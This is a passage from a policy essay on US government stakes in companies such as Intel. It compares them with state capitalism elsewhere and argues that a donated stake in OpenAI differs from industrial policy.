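A study of Brazil may be the most relevant, though it rarely comes up in the American debate. Carlos Inoue, Sergio Lazzarini and Aldo Musacchio looked at minority stakes that Brazil's development bank took in listed companies. On average, the stakes were associated with higher returns on assets, and with more investment at companies that had good opportunities but little access to finance. The benefits were smaller when the company belonged to a large business group, and they shrank as Brazil's financial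 institutions developed.

This fits Datta's argument well. A minority stake can help a company that can't raise money elsewhere, and does less for one that can. The United States has the deepest capital markets in the world, so fewer companies should need such help there than in Brazil. On this evidence, xLight or a small quantum company is a better candidate for a government stake than Intel or IBM.

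### Is it state capitalism?

People on both left and right use this label for Trump's deals, though they disagree about what is wrong with them. The Cato Institute's *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* uses the term "state corporatism" instead, and cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's warning that competition can't be mixed freely with central planning. From the left, the LPE Project describes the Intel deal as "capital without control, ownership without governance", and objects that the public gets too little say.

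| Feature | American stakes since 2025 | General Motors and AIG | China's largest state companies | Temasek's companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share size | Mostly minority stakes | 60% and 92% at their highest | Usually a controlling stake | From small stakes to majorities |
| Control | Few or no independent votes at the technology companies; a veto at US Steel | Government replaced top executives | Communist Party chooses top executives | Company boards, with Temasek voting as an investor |
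| Duration | No general exit plan | About five years | Permanent in important industries | Open-ended, with regular sales |
| Political direction | Officials press companies case by case | Mostly limited to the rescue | National plans and party instructions | Commercial mandate |

The label is a poor fit if judged by ownership alone. The announced deals total about $30 billion, equal to around 0.05% of the value of US listed companies, which is more than $60 trillion. Most of the technology stakes also carry weak formal powers or none.

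The administration has steered business politically by demanding a chief executive's resignation, recommending a supplier to other companies, and using a veto to keep a steel plant open. Tan reportedly called Lutnick before announcing Intel's August share sale, and Lutnick approved. Large shareholders often get such calls, but the government, unlike most of them, also controls the company's export licences.

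Much of the government's steering of companies doesn't depend on owning shares. Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism* traces this trend to Biden's industrial policy and cites the Nvidia and AMD export deal, which involved no shares, as an example from Trump's second term.

The terms of any future government stake in an AI company are more important than its size. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A small stake with a board seat can matter more than 10% of Intel without one.

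The United States still doesn't have a state-capitalist economy like China's. It has a small portfolio of shares and a president who intervenes personally in particular companies, and his interventions are closer to state capitalism than the shareholding is. The holdings could still matter if the government keeps them for a long time. Congress hasn't required it to sell any, and politicians in both parties have started to see uses for them. Lincicome wants Congress to set terms now for selling the shares, before the holdings become permanent, which seems wise even if some of the purchases were justified.

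### A gift from a company that doesn't need the money

None of the industrial-policy arguments applies well to a donated stake in OpenAI or one of its competitors. The United States has several leading AI labs, and private investors have been eager to fund them. Mallaby thinks the country would hardly be affected if OpenAI disappeared, because its rivals would remain. Hillman has described the proposed stake as closer to political insurance than to industrial policy.

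Mallaby suspects that OpenAI is weaker than it looks. He estimates that it really raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in its last fundraising. If he is right, OpenAI might need patient capital, but giving away 5% of its shares wouldn't supply any. The giveaway could reassure other investors, who might expect the government to steer contracts to a company it partly owned. That would help OpenAI and hurt its competitors, with no obvious gain in national security.

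Taxpayers also have no investment in OpenAI that would entitle them to a return. Altman's and Trump's argument for sharing the gains is about who should own the wealth from a successful industry, and it applies whether or not the industry needs money.

Security might justify a golden share, which would give the government a veto over certain company decisions. Datta allows that a government may need a veto in extraordinary circumstances, and it could use one, for example, to stop a lab from selling its most dangerous models to a foreign buyer. The 5% stake under discussion would give the government a share of profits, but no one has announced that it would include a veto.

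A gift of shares would avoid some of the objections to the Intel deal. The government would risk no money, and if every leading lab gave the same percentage, officials wouldn't have to choose among them. The proposal could be worth accepting if it spreads wealth better than a tax would. The Intel stake isn't a precedent for it, because the case for supporting Intel rests on a shortage of American chip factories, and there is no shortage of American AI labs.
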